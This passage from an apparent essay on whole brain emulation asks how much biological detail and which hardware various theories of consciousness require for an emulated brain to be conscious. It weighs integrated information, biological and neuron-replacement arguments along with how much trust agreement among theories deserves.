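| Finer software | Apical dendrite | Coupling between two parts of one neuron | 5 | Yes (inferred) |
| No software on ordinary hardware | Life-based and bodily | A body that keeps itself going and senses its own state | None | No (proponents) |
| No software on ordinary hardware | Integrated information | Physical parts that constrain one another as a whole | None | No (proponents) |
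| No software on ordinary hardware | Electromagnetic field | A real field that unites the neurons' information | None | No (classification) |
| No software on ordinary hardware | Quantum | Real quantum events of a particular kind | None | No (classification) |

### Theories that coarse software could satisfy

In global workspace theory, specialist processes compete for a workspace with limited capacity, and whatever enters it becomes conscious because all the other processes can then use it. In higher-order theory, seeing red becomes conscious when the system also represents itself as seeing red. Recurrent processing theorists hold that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. In attention schema theory, awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention, comparable to the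 model of the body's posture that it uses to control movement. Predictive processing theorists describe perception as a constantly updated guess about the causes of sensory signals, and some add that the guess becomes conscious when the system receives it back as a new input.

Chandaria and colleagues place all five at the computational level, as they are usually interpreted. A program with the right organisation would then qualify even if it contained no brain parts, so level 1 could be enough. Language models give some evidence that such organisation can arise without neurons. Chandaria and colleagues report a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found a small set of internal representations that many later computations use. The set has limited capacity and settles on one reading of an ambiguous input in an all-or-none way. Other researchers accept that this set exists but dispute whether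 it amounts to a global workspace.

Unlike someone designing a program, a builder who copies a scanned brain doesn't know which parts implement the workspace or the model of attention, and so has to preserve them without understanding them. Level 2 gives each region a single unit, which can't hold the particular sight or thought that the region is passing on. Level 3 is the coarsest level at which patterns across many groups of neurons could carry that content.

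Synchrony theories need slightly more detail. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness depends on neurons firing in step, about 40 times a second. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's dynamic core is a large, constantly changing cluster of neurons that interact far more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. A level 3 model averages activity over time and may blur the timing that synchrony depends on, so it is safer to place these theories at level 4.

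Three of these placements depend on how one reads the theory. Chandaria and colleagues point out that recurrent processing, global workspace and predictive processing theories can each be read as a claim about an algorithm or about physical causes. In a brain, neurons in early and late visual areas physically constrain one another at the same time. On an ordinary chip, the program calculates the effect of one simulated neuron on another by moving numbers between memory and processor. A theorist who thinks the physical feedback is what matters would move recurrent processing theory from the coarse group to the group that no software on ordinary hardware satisfies. Global workspace theory would move there too if "ignition", the sudden spread of self-sustaining activity across the cortex, has to happen physically and not just in simulation.

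So the coarse group is smaller for someone who accepts the physical readings, whether or not agreement within that group is evidence that coarse emulations would be conscious.

### A theory that needs finer software

Some cortical neurons have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches towards the surface of the brain. Signals from the senses tend to arrive near the cell body, and feedback from other regions tends to arrive at the far end of the branch. In 2020 Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed that conscious processing depends on coupling between these two parts of the cell, which lets feedback amplify the neuron's response to sensory signals. Levels 1 to 4 leave out this mechanism because a point neuron has no separate parts to couple.

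A model that divides each of these neurons into two linked compartments could represent the coupling with far less detail than a full level 5 model of channels and currents. A functionalist might argue that only the amplification matters to the theory, and that a network of point neurons could perform it with extra units. On that reading, the apical dendrite is just how mammals produce the amplification, and the theory joins the coarse group. But the theory as stated describes a mechanism in cells, so taking it literally requires compartments.

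The "yes" for ordinary computers in this row is an inference about the theory, and Aru's later work with Borjan Milinkovic suggests that Aru may well disagree with it.

### Integrated information theory

Proponents of integrated information theory, who deny that simulated brains are conscious, start from the properties of experience and infer what kind of physical system could have it. An experience is informative, because it rules out the many others one might have had. It is also unified. For example, we see a whole face rather than a separate nose and mouth. They conclude that the physical system must have matching properties, so its present state must limit which states could have come before and which can come next, and the system must do this as a whole.

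The quantity Φ (phi) measures that wholeness as the amount of this self-constraint lost when one divides the system into parts in the way that loses the least. A heap of sand has a Φ close to zero, because its grains have no joint effect on the heap beyond what each does alone. A network whose units all influence one another can have a high Φ.

Φ is a property of physical objects, so one has to examine the machine running an emulation to find out whether the emulation is conscious. The theory's proponents explain in *Consciousness* that one should take the computer's real components, such as its transistors, work out how they constrain one another, and find the scale at which Φ is highest. They expect to find nothing on the scale of a person's consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the computer would probably break down into many parts with hardly any causal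 structure of their own, rather than form a single causal entity.

Chandaria and colleagues describe a worked example by Findlay and colleagues. A network of four on-off units has a Φ of about 391 "intrinsic bits", the unit used in integrated information theory. A computer with 117 units, built to give the same outputs, has a Φ below 6. A computational functionalist can accept this result because the two devices run different algorithms and so might differ in consciousness on either view.

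A second example is harder to dismiss. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses three devices, each with three on-off units, that count pulses and signal when they reach eight. All three step through the same cycle of eight states, and relabelling the states one to one turns any device into any other. By the strict definition in the 2008 roadmap, each is therefore a perfect emulation of the others. But their units are wired differently. One device forms a single whole with a rich causal structure, another forms a whole with a sparser structure, and the third has no Φ as a whole and splits into two smaller systems. If integrated information theory is right, a perfect emulation can lack the experience of the original.

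Proponents of integrated information theory say that one should examine a system at every scale and keep the scale with the highest Φ. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked why they don't look at a computer running a brain emulation more abstractly. At some level of abstraction, the computer is a network of interacting neurons, so one might expect a high Φ there. As Campero and colleagues explain, the reply is that the simulated neurons affect one another only through components such as a serial processor, which keeps Φ low at every level of abstraction.

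Simulating the brain in finer detail therefore wouldn't make the emulation conscious, since the software would still run on the same processor. This could reassure the laboratory emulating a mouse, because even a very detailed model of an animal in pain would feel nothing on an ordinary computer, but the person hoping to survive as an upload would die whatever the resolution.

Different hardware might change this conclusion. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as humans. Chandaria and colleagues suggest neuromorphic chips as a step towards this. In these chips, each artificial neuron sends a pulse once it has received enough input, without waiting for a central clock, and the component that stores a connection's strength can also do the processing. The wiring would have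 to be physical, because a chip that saved space by using one circuit to update a thousand neurons in turn would bring back the bottleneck.

Resolution then becomes a question of how finely the chip's parts must copy the brain's. According to the theory, they must copy it at the scale where the brain's Φ is highest. Nobody has been able to calculate that scale for anything close to the size of a brain.

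Critics object that the theory is nearly impossible to test by behaviour. A network in which signals move only forward has a Φ of zero but can in principle reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs, so if the theory is right, an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats a brain and its digital simulation as a much larger pair of this kind, in which both behave alike but only the brain is conscious. The theory's proponents accept this consequence and hold that consciousness is about "being" and not "doing". Their position is consistent, but it means that support for what the theory implies about emulations has to come from its opening claims about experience and from studies of living brains, because no test of an emulation could add to it.

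Chandaria and colleagues construct a version of the theory that requires integration in the algorithm rather than in physical parts. Under this version, an emulation that preserved the brain's pattern of mutual influence would be conscious on any hardware.

### Electromagnetic and quantum theories

Johnjoe McFadden holds that consciousness is information integrated in the brain's electromagnetic field. When many neurons fire together, their small fields add up to a larger one, which influences how the neurons fire next. A level 5 emulation tracks the currents that create this field, and software could calculate the field's shape from them. But the chip's own field would look nothing like it, since engineers design chips to suppress stray fields. Hardware built to produce rich, integrated fields might be conscious under this theory. Even if the theory is wrong, an emulation that ignores the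 field's effect on neurons may get some of the spikes wrong.

In the best-known quantum theory, proposed by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, moments of consciousness occur when quantum states collapse inside microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its structure. Hartmut Neven proposes instead that experience occurs when such states form. On either view, an ordinary computer running a level 11 model would only simulate these events, but they might actually occur in a quantum computer.

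The evidence for these quantum theories is weak. Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in the brain lose coherence within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, at least ten billion times faster than neural activity, which takes 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Hameroff and colleagues dispute the calculation, and reports of longer-lasting quantum effects in microtubules remain contested.

### Whether the brain's computation comes apart from its material

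Biological objections to conscious software are more popular than quantum ones and harder to assess. Some are reasons to emulate the brain in finer detail, and others are reasons to think no software would be conscious, but the same author often makes both kinds of objection.

Ordinary computers carry out Turing computation, which manipulates symbols by rules. The order of the steps matters, but their duration doesn't. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that brains may also depend on other kinds of function, such as continuous electromagnetic fields, precise timing, and neurotransmitters that diffuse freely through the tissue. Digital computers can generally only approximate these. Other functions, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular materials. Seth doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but argues that it may have to be closer to a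 living system than a conventional computer is.

Seth's positive proposal is that people experience the brain's predictions about the body's internal state as feelings and moods. The brain makes these predictions to keep heart rate, glucose and much else within safe limits. An emulation could include a simulated body at level 6, with simulated glucose that ran low, but the shortage would not threaten the machine. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger version of this view. On the weaker version, consciousness depends on self-regulation, which only living things can achieve. On the stronger version, the living process is itself part of what consciousness is. Someone who accepted that self-regulation matters, but thought that a simulated body could supply it, would place the theory in the finer-software group, at about level 6.

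Theorists who tie experience to acting in a world would also require the emulation to have a body and surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues doubt that a virtual world would satisfy these theorists, since its obstacles and delays are only programmed parameters. If so, a builder might have to put the emulation in a robot.

Functionalists reply that self-maintenance is how consciousness happened to evolve and may not be part of what it is. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Functionalists can also argue that if the brain's own random fluctuations are larger than the errors of a good digital approximation, the brain can't be relying on the extra precision of continuous processes. This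 is a strong reply if the issue is what the brain can compute, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that experience depends on the continuous process itself.

Campero and colleagues draw the same distinction. The brain's analogue methods may be just its way of carrying out a function that a digital machine could also carry out, or consciousness may require analogue processing itself. They think the second possibility would rule out consciousness in digital machines but not in neuromorphic ones. They see timing as less of an obstacle for software, because a computation can be defined so that finishing each step on time is part of the task, and a digital machine can meet that requirement by running at the right speed. The requirement matters for emulations, which may run much slower than a brain or stop overnight. Shiller asks what would happen to an experience if someone paused the underlying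 computation halfway through for a thousand years. If consciousness depends on physical timing, the same program on the same chip might be conscious only when it runs at about the speed of a brain.

Chandaria and colleagues explain that Ned Block separates the role a process plays in the brain from the mechanism that plays it, the realiser. The roles and the biological mechanisms occur together in every human, so studying humans can't show which of them consciousness depends on. Block's "meat hypothesis" is that the mechanism matters as well as the role. The hypothesis concerns how the mechanism works, not which chemicals it uses, so other ions could replace sodium and potassium.

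Block cites comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, as a clue. During at least one stage of life, their nervous system is almost entirely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the outside world. The animals that biologists consider good candidates for consciousness all belong to lineages whose neurons signal to one another chemically. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers very few lineages, and comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways, including the size and complexity of their nervous systems.

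A natural reply is that the mechanisms may themselves be computations at a smaller scale. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* reports that Block expects this reply, and answers that anyone who keeps going down will eventually reach something that isn't computational. For an emulator, the reply is about resolution. If the important mechanism is the release and spread of neurotransmitters, builders can represent it at level 6 or finer. Block then has to answer that representing the mechanism isn't enough, which returns the argument to the hurricane and the calculator. An emulation would separate the role from the mechanism, as Block's question requires, but the experiment would be useless because the emulation would report the same experiences whether or not it had them.

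Milinkovic and Aru deny that the brain has an algorithm that could be copied separately from its physical material. Milinkovic's summary, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026), gives three features of the brain's computation. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes shape continuous voltages and chemical gradients, which in turn shape the spikes. It is scale-inseparable, because causes run through ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain at once. It has a metabolic basis, because the brain has limited energy and saves it by tightly coupling these scales. Milinkovic concludes that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", so changing the material changes the computation. Consciousness may therefore need a different kind of physical machine, though not necessarily one made of carbon.

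Evidence that the brain's scales are coupled doesn't show that consciousness depends on the brain's material. If ion channels and brain-wide rhythms affect each other, a model that omits either will be inaccurate, and builders need more detailed software. If no level is safe to omit, emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom accepted in the roadmap. Neither result implies that a program that included everything would lack experience. The scales of a turbulent fluid can't be separated either, yet a simulation that tracked all of them would still predict its flow correctly. To rule out software altogether, Milinkovic and Aru need the further claim, which functionalists deny, that a computation in living tissue is the physical process itself and not a pattern that something else could share.

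Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed links between consciousness and biology don't settle whether an artificial system could be conscious. The link that would settle it is that consciousness requires biological states, at least under the laws of nature. Block, and Milinkovic and Aru, don't go that far, because they allow that some non-biological machine might have the right kind of process. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes Seth's view as "substrate flexibility", which lies between functionalism and the claim that only biological systems can be conscious. These arguments therefore count much more against an emulation on a conventional computer than against every possible emulation.

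### Resolution and hardware are separate choices

Builders of an emulation therefore have to choose both how much biological detail the software represents and what kind of machine runs it. Chandaria and colleagues offer a Bayesian model for weighing theories of this kind against one another, but any such weighing has to account for both choices.

A person who wants to survive as an upload can cover more theories by adding detail to the software, but no kind of machine has the properties of all the others. A neuromorphic chip might have the causal structure that integrated information theory requires, but it would have no metabolism and probably the wrong electromagnetic field. A quantum computer might host the events that Penrose or Neven describe and still lack the physical properties that other theories require. Even the most advanced machine would not cover every theory, so a candidate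 for uploading has to decide which ones to take seriously.

A research laboratory has the easier task, because an ordinary computer is the cheapest option and the one on which the fewest theories predict experience. It should still notice when an engineering decision changes the odds that a model is conscious. If the laboratory moved its level 4 mouse model to a neuromorphic chip to save electricity, the model might become more likely to be conscious even if its code stayed the same.

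## Judge whether the theories' agreement on coarse resolution deserves trust

A level 4 emulation, which copies a brain as a spiking network, would satisfy global workspace, higher-order, recurrent processing, attention schema and predictive processing theories on their usual readings. Because the theorists began from different ideas about what makes a brain conscious, a builder who doesn't know which theory is true might hope to rely on their agreement and accept that level 4 is enough.

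This argument could be strong even if the builder doesn't have much confidence in any one theory. Suppose the builder starts out undecided about whether level 4 is enough for consciousness, so the odds are 1:1. Suppose too that each theory is only modest evidence, in that theorists were twice as likely to come up with a theory that level 4 satisfies if level 4 is enough as if it isn't. Each theory then doubles the odds, so five theories raise them to 32:1, a probability of about 97 per cent.

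This sum assumes that each theory adds independent evidence. Philosophers of science have debated for decades when that assumption is fair.

### What agreement between models is worth

Robustness analysis is the practice of looking for results that several models share. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that every model in ecology contains artificial simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications and not from nature. He proposed attacking one problem with several models that simplify it differently, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he considered the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. One model divided the environment into two distinct habitats, another allowed a continuous range, and a third added simple genetics. All three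 supported the claim.

Levins also described two models that agreed only because they shared an unintended effect. Both implied that a species able to multiply faster will have a smaller average population. One was the logistic equation, in which a population grows towards a ceiling, and the other was a system of many predators and prey with no ceiling. Levins traced both results to r, which represents how fast a population can grow. In these models, a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which may not happen in nature. Adding a term for outside predators to the logistic equation can reverse the result. Any other model with the same unintended effect would have agreed too.

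Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, discusses a more general objection that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised in 1993. They argued that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true. Otherwise the models may all be false, and so may the result. Levins replied that biologists don't rely on agreement alone but also use observation to choose the assumption their models share and to test the predictions that follow from it.

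Weisberg defends a limited version of the method with the example of a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn their catches into offspring. The ratio of predators to prey is therefore rb/m. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. The ratio also falls in models that limit the number of prey or the appetite of each predator. Weisberg concludes from these models that if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things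 being equal. Applying this to real sharks and cod requires checking that their numbers are controlled in that way.

Climate science is a harder case because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concludes that agreement among today's models on an interesting hypothesis about the future climate doesn't show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. The usual explanation is that the models aren't independent enough, because they leave out the same processes and share the same risky idealisations.

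Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks this diagnosis asks for too much independence. Agreement supports a hypothesis as long as each source is more likely to favour the hypothesis if it is true than if it is false, and the sources are not so similar that their overlap cancels out their combined weight. Dethier thinks the problem lies in the questions climate scientists ask. Agreement can help decide between a hypothesis and its negation, but it does little to decide between hypotheses that overlap, such as two temperature ranges that share most of their values.

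Levels of resolution overlap in the same way, since a level 5 emulation would satisfy any theory that a level 4 one does. So even if the theories agreed perfectly that level 4 is enough, the only reason to prefer it to level 5 would be that it is cheaper. Their agreement could at most make someone planning an upload more confident that level 4 isn't too coarse, and only if the theorists could have made mistakes independently of one another.

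### A shared assumption

The five groups of theorists disagree about which computation makes a brain conscious, but on the usual reading they all assume computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. This shared assumption plays the same role as the control of the two populations in Weisberg's example. The theories' agreement supports the claim that if computational functionalism is true, level 4 is probably detailed enough, but it doesn't support computational functionalism itself.

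This limits how much the theories' agreement can show. Suppose a builder has a credence of 0.6 in computational functionalism. The probability that a level 4 emulation on an ordinary computer is conscious is then 0.6 times its probability if the view is true, plus 0.4 times its probability if the view is false. The five theories affect only the first term, which can't exceed 0.6. Using the 97 per cent calculated above, that term is 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.58. With a hundred agreeing theories, it would be just under 0.6.

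The remaining 0.4 covers integrated information theory, theories that tie consciousness to life, and the other views on which running the right program isn't enough. These are serious rivals to the five theories, so nobody knows that one of the five is true, which is why Orzack and Sober's objection applies.

The theories' success in experiments gives the builder no reason to raise their credence in computational functionalism because, as Block pointed out, roles and the mechanisms that fill them always occur together in humans. An experiment that supports workspace theory equally supports the view that a workspace is conscious only when it is made of living neurons.

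### Shared evidence

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from contrast experiments on people. Researchers show someone a barely visible stimulus, such as a word that appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. The person sees the word on some trials but not on others, and the researchers compare brain activity in the two cases.

They usually record that activity with coarse instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, and each reading covers a block of tissue that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Electroencephalography (EEG) is much faster, but it measures voltages at the scalp, which reflect the combined activity of enormous numbers of cells. These instruments can show that activity spread to the front of the brain, or that later visual areas sent signals back to earlier ones, but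 not what happened in a dendrite or at a single synapse.

Even if consciousness depended on something finer, such as the way particular neurons release their neurotransmitters, the fMRI and EEG recordings would have looked the same, and theorists who relied on them would probably have proposed the same theories. Dethier's condition that a source must be more likely to favour a hypothesis if it is true than if it is false therefore fails, or nearly fails, and the theories' agreement is very weak evidence that a coarse resolution is enough. Researchers who work on single cells have proposed a finer-grained theory, the apical dendrite theory.

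This may be too harsh, since some contrast experiments use electrodes inside the brain, and theorists also draw on brain injuries, anaesthesia and general arguments about the mind. So suppose the shared evidence does count for something and doubles the odds. If all five theories rest on it, they are effectively five copies of one theory, and the evidence should double the odds only once, to 2:1, which is a probability of 67 per cent. Doubling the odds for each theory counts the same evidence five times and gives 32:1, which is 16 times too high.

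The number of independent sources is probably between one and five. The table shows how the result changes with that number, before and after multiplying by a credence of 0.6 in computational functionalism.

| Independent sources | Odds that level 4 is enough, if computational functionalism is true | Probability | After multiplying by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4:1 | 80% | 0.48 |
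| 3 | 8:1 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 32:1 | 97% | 0.58 |

The starting odds and the doubling are invented for illustration, and a builder could reasonably choose other values. With any values, the builder still has to estimate how many separate sources of evidence there are, and the number of theories is a poor estimate.

### Detail that theorists leave out

A theorist might leave ion channels out of a theory because he or she thinks they make no difference to consciousness, or because the theory was meant to explain something else. Only in the first case is the omission a claim about the resolution an emulation needs.

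These two cases are hard to tell apart because of the specificity problem, which Shevlin (2021) raised for animals and artificial systems in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*. *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about the paper, lists questions that workspace theorists would have to answer, including how simple the sharing of information can be and still count as a global workspace, and whether the workspace needs particular human abilities, such as planning, self-awareness or the coordination of memories of past events. The same questions arise about biological detail, and a theorist who hasn't decided whether a workspace needs planning is unlikely to have decided whether it needs dendrites.

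Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of workspace theory, thinks that simulations of the relevant cortical architecture are feasible and sees "no reason why they would not lead to an artificial consciousness" (quoted in Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2021) similarly suggests that the competition between sensory and frontal areas is probably just how humans make information widely available. Mandelbaum adds that the self-monitoring in higher-order theory could happen in many kinds of machinery, and can't think of a higher-order theorist who isn't a functionalist. So at least some defenders of these two theories do agree on coarse resolution. Agreement is less clear for recurrent processing theory, which describes feedback between areas of living cortex.

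There is also reason not to read every omission from a theory as a claim that the detail is unnecessary. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that many theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple physical or software systems are conscious to some degree. For example, a short program can broadcast a number to all its subroutines, and another can keep a record of its own states. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the theories, or these readings of them, could be wrong, and they hold that a significant degree of consciousness needs significant computation and complexity. A builder who agrees accepts that a theory can leave out something necessary. Bostrom and Shulman also write that "sufficiently high-fidelity" emulations would be conscious, but they don't specify the fidelity.

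Shevlin's proposed solution builds on philosopher Jonathan Birch's "theory-light" approach. Investigators who follow it assume only that conscious perception makes certain abilities easier, and look for those abilities in animals. This could help with an octopus, which evolved its abilities separately from humans, but it helps much less with an emulation, because a good copy of a brain would have the abilities whether or not it had conscious experiences.

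### How well confirmed the theories are

Agreement would count for more if experiments had shown that one of the theories was largely right. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of workspace theory against integrated information theory in *Nature*. Proponents of both theories helped design the test and committed to predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with fMRI, with magnetic sensors outside the head, and with electrodes inside the skulls of patients who had them for medical reasons.

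Integrated information theorists expected the back of the cortex to represent what a person saw for as long as the image lasted, while areas there stayed in step with one another. Activity there did last as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony. Workspace theorists expected the front of the brain to represent what the person saw, with a burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found information about the image in part of the frontal cortex, and synchrony between frontal and early visual areas. But the frontal areas represented only some features of what people saw, and there was little sign of the burst when the image vanished.

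Neither theory did well enough in the experiment for a builder to rely on it. The experiment also had no bearing on resolution, because both theories' predictions concerned which brain regions were active and when. Even if workspace theorists had been right on every point, the result would have been compatible with consciousness needing detail far below level 4. It also could not have shown whether software can be conscious, a question on which the two theories give opposite answers.

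Workspace theory also faces an older challenge, which Block bases on George Sperling's 1960 experiments. Sperling briefly showed subjects twelve letters in three rows. When asked to report as many as possible, they managed three or four. But if a cue picked out one row after the letters had disappeared, they could report three or four from that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters but have access to only a few, which would mean that consciousness isn't the same as availability in a workspace. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about this interpretation, as Mandelbaum notes, but the challenge is another reason to keep credence in workspace theory, and in other theories that rely on access, well short of certainty.

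### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Some support for the idea that software can be conscious doesn't depend on any particular theory or on contrast experiments. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) argues that any two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs.

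Agar, who opposes uploading, supposed that a patient's mind could disappear unnoticed as implants replaced the brain. Chalmers considers the same operation and finds this very hard to believe. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a robot with the same organisation as a conscious person, but with silicon chips for neurons, feels nothing. Surgeons could turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The person's experience would have to disappear at some point. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature involves that kind of jump.

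Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through having his neurons replaced by chips. If experience faded gradually during the replacement, Joe at a basketball game would see tepid pink where the uniforms ought to look bright red, and hear the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe's chips and neurons interact just as the original neurons did, so he would sincerely describe bright red uniforms and a deafening noise. He would be conscious and fully rational, yet wrong about almost every detail of his experience. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that the experience never faded.

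Searle describes a different patient, who realises with horror that everything is going dark but hears a voice they can't control say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that the patient has nothing to form this new belief with, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle wouldn't say that the chips have beliefs.

Chalmers uses a switch to argue against the possibility that chips would preserve experience but change its character, for instance from red to blue. If they did, two brains somewhere in the series would differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but see noticeably different colours. Surgeons could install the chip version of that tenth beside the neurons and switch between them. An apple would then look red, then blue, then red again, and the person looking straight at it would notice no change. Chalmers originally preferred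 the switch argument but, Mogensen reports, now considers the argument from Joe stronger.

#### The resolution these arguments support

Chalmers defines a fine enough grain as one that fixes a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough in the brain, and a coarser level might be. This gives less support to spiking networks than is sometimes thought, because the chips that replace neurons in Chalmers's thought experiment do far more than point neurons. They receive and send both chemical and electrical signals, and they match the neuron in every response. If glia play a real part, chips replace them too.

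The argument therefore supports level 4 only if a level 4 model reproduces the brain's dispositions. If it doesn't, the emulation has a different organisation from the brain, and the argument doesn't apply. This turns a question about consciousness into one about accuracy, which researchers can investigate by comparing point neurons with real ones. But a real emulation will be only approximately right, and Chalmers's argument is about exact copies, so a builder must also assume that small errors in organisation cause only small changes in experience.

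An emulation also differs from a brain full of chips because one processor may do the work of millions of neurons. Chalmers tries to cover this case by replacing neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another. The people then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything, much as an ordinary computer runs a simulation. An integrated information theorist would reject the conclusion that experience survives, because the physical parts no longer constrain one another as neurons do, and would have to accept that a being like Joe is possible. Chalmers also concedes that the switch argument leaves a small loophole about speed, since nobody can swap a circuit for one that runs much faster or slower. Most emulations would run at a different speed from a brain, but Chalmers thinks it arbitrary to suppose that speed could change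 the character of experience when nothing else could.

The same reasoning might justify much coarser copies. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses a version of the switch argument to claim that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as a brain's do has the same mental life, whatever happens in between. If surgeons replaced a tenth of the brain with a box that sent the right signals, the rest of the brain would work as before, however the box worked inside. But this view implies that a device called Blockhead has a mind. Blockhead is a computer that looks up each pattern of sensory signals in an immense set of spreadsheets and sends the listed commands to the muscles. Anyone who finds a conscious spreadsheet absurd has to explain why the argument works for a chip but not for the box. If Pelczar is right, a laboratory can't rely on coarse resolution to keep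 a model unconscious, since even a level 1 program would have the brain's mental life if it matched the brain's inputs and outputs.

#### How a critic can resist them

Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, whose introspection is failing badly. Chalmers replies that Joe's mind works as well as the original because it has the same organisation, but Block points out that this assumes organisation determines how well a mind works. Mogensen finds Block's objection understandable but expects that someone could repair the argument, since something strange is clearly happening in Joe's case.

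Mogensen offers a different way out, based on vagueness. If consciousness is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, as water is a liquid made of H₂O, then the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose metal is gradually replaced with gold. At some point nobody can say whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of Plato. Likewise, Joe never sees pink. It becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, so there is no conscious person who is wrong about what the uniforms look like.

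This reply works only if there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to imagine. It also needs a strong kind of holism. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision and no others. We would expect Joe to go blind while still hearing the crowd, which brings back the problem of a conscious person who is badly mistaken. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the rest of the brain can't support experiences of its own, because each part is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. Both assumptions are defensible, but few people would adopt them unless they already doubted that chips could be conscious.

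The replacement arguments are still the best reason to raise one's credence in computational functionalism, which agreement among the theories can't do. If the arguments raised a builder's credence from 0.6 to 0.75, the ceiling on what the theories can contribute would also rise to 0.75. But the arguments give no reason to think a coarse model is enough unless it reproduces the brain's dispositions.

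### Mandelbaum's case against coarse emulation

Mandelbaum argues that a copy of the brain's wiring diagram, its connectome, would leave out too much to have a mind like the original's. Every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans* is subject to neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. These chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In humans, drugs that act on this chemistry can bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum infers that anyone who wants to explain such states must either accept a biological theory of consciousness or become a "subneural functionalist", who holds that the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below.

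The evidence is good, and it shows that a wiring diagram alone would not be enough. It is weaker evidence against level 4, which also includes the firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses. A modeller can add a few variables for the amount of dopamine in a region and its effect on the neurons there, without simulating any molecules. The drugs don't show that such a model would miss anything, because a drug that calms someone also changes how their neurons fire. To show that the chemistry matters separately, researchers would need two brains with the same firing but different experiences, and nobody has an independent way to tell that the experiences differ. So Mandelbaum's two options leave out a milder one, in which neurons and synapses perform the important functions and chemistry sets their parameters.

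Mandelbaum adds that subneural functionalism would remove the main attraction of emulation, which is that builders can copy a brain without understanding it. The lower the level of the important functions, the more builders need to know. This is true if knowledge means data, but finer levels require less theory. Either way, an emulation that had to go down to molecules would be infeasible for a long time.

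Mandelbaum also argues that an unconscious upload might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it might not even have beliefs. If so, builders could recognise an unconscious upload by its inactivity. But an emulation that reproduced the causes of a person's behaviour would send the same commands to the muscles whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum's worry applies to emulations that omit the chemistry behind motivation, and their builders would notice the omission because the behaviour would be wrong.

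### What experts forecast

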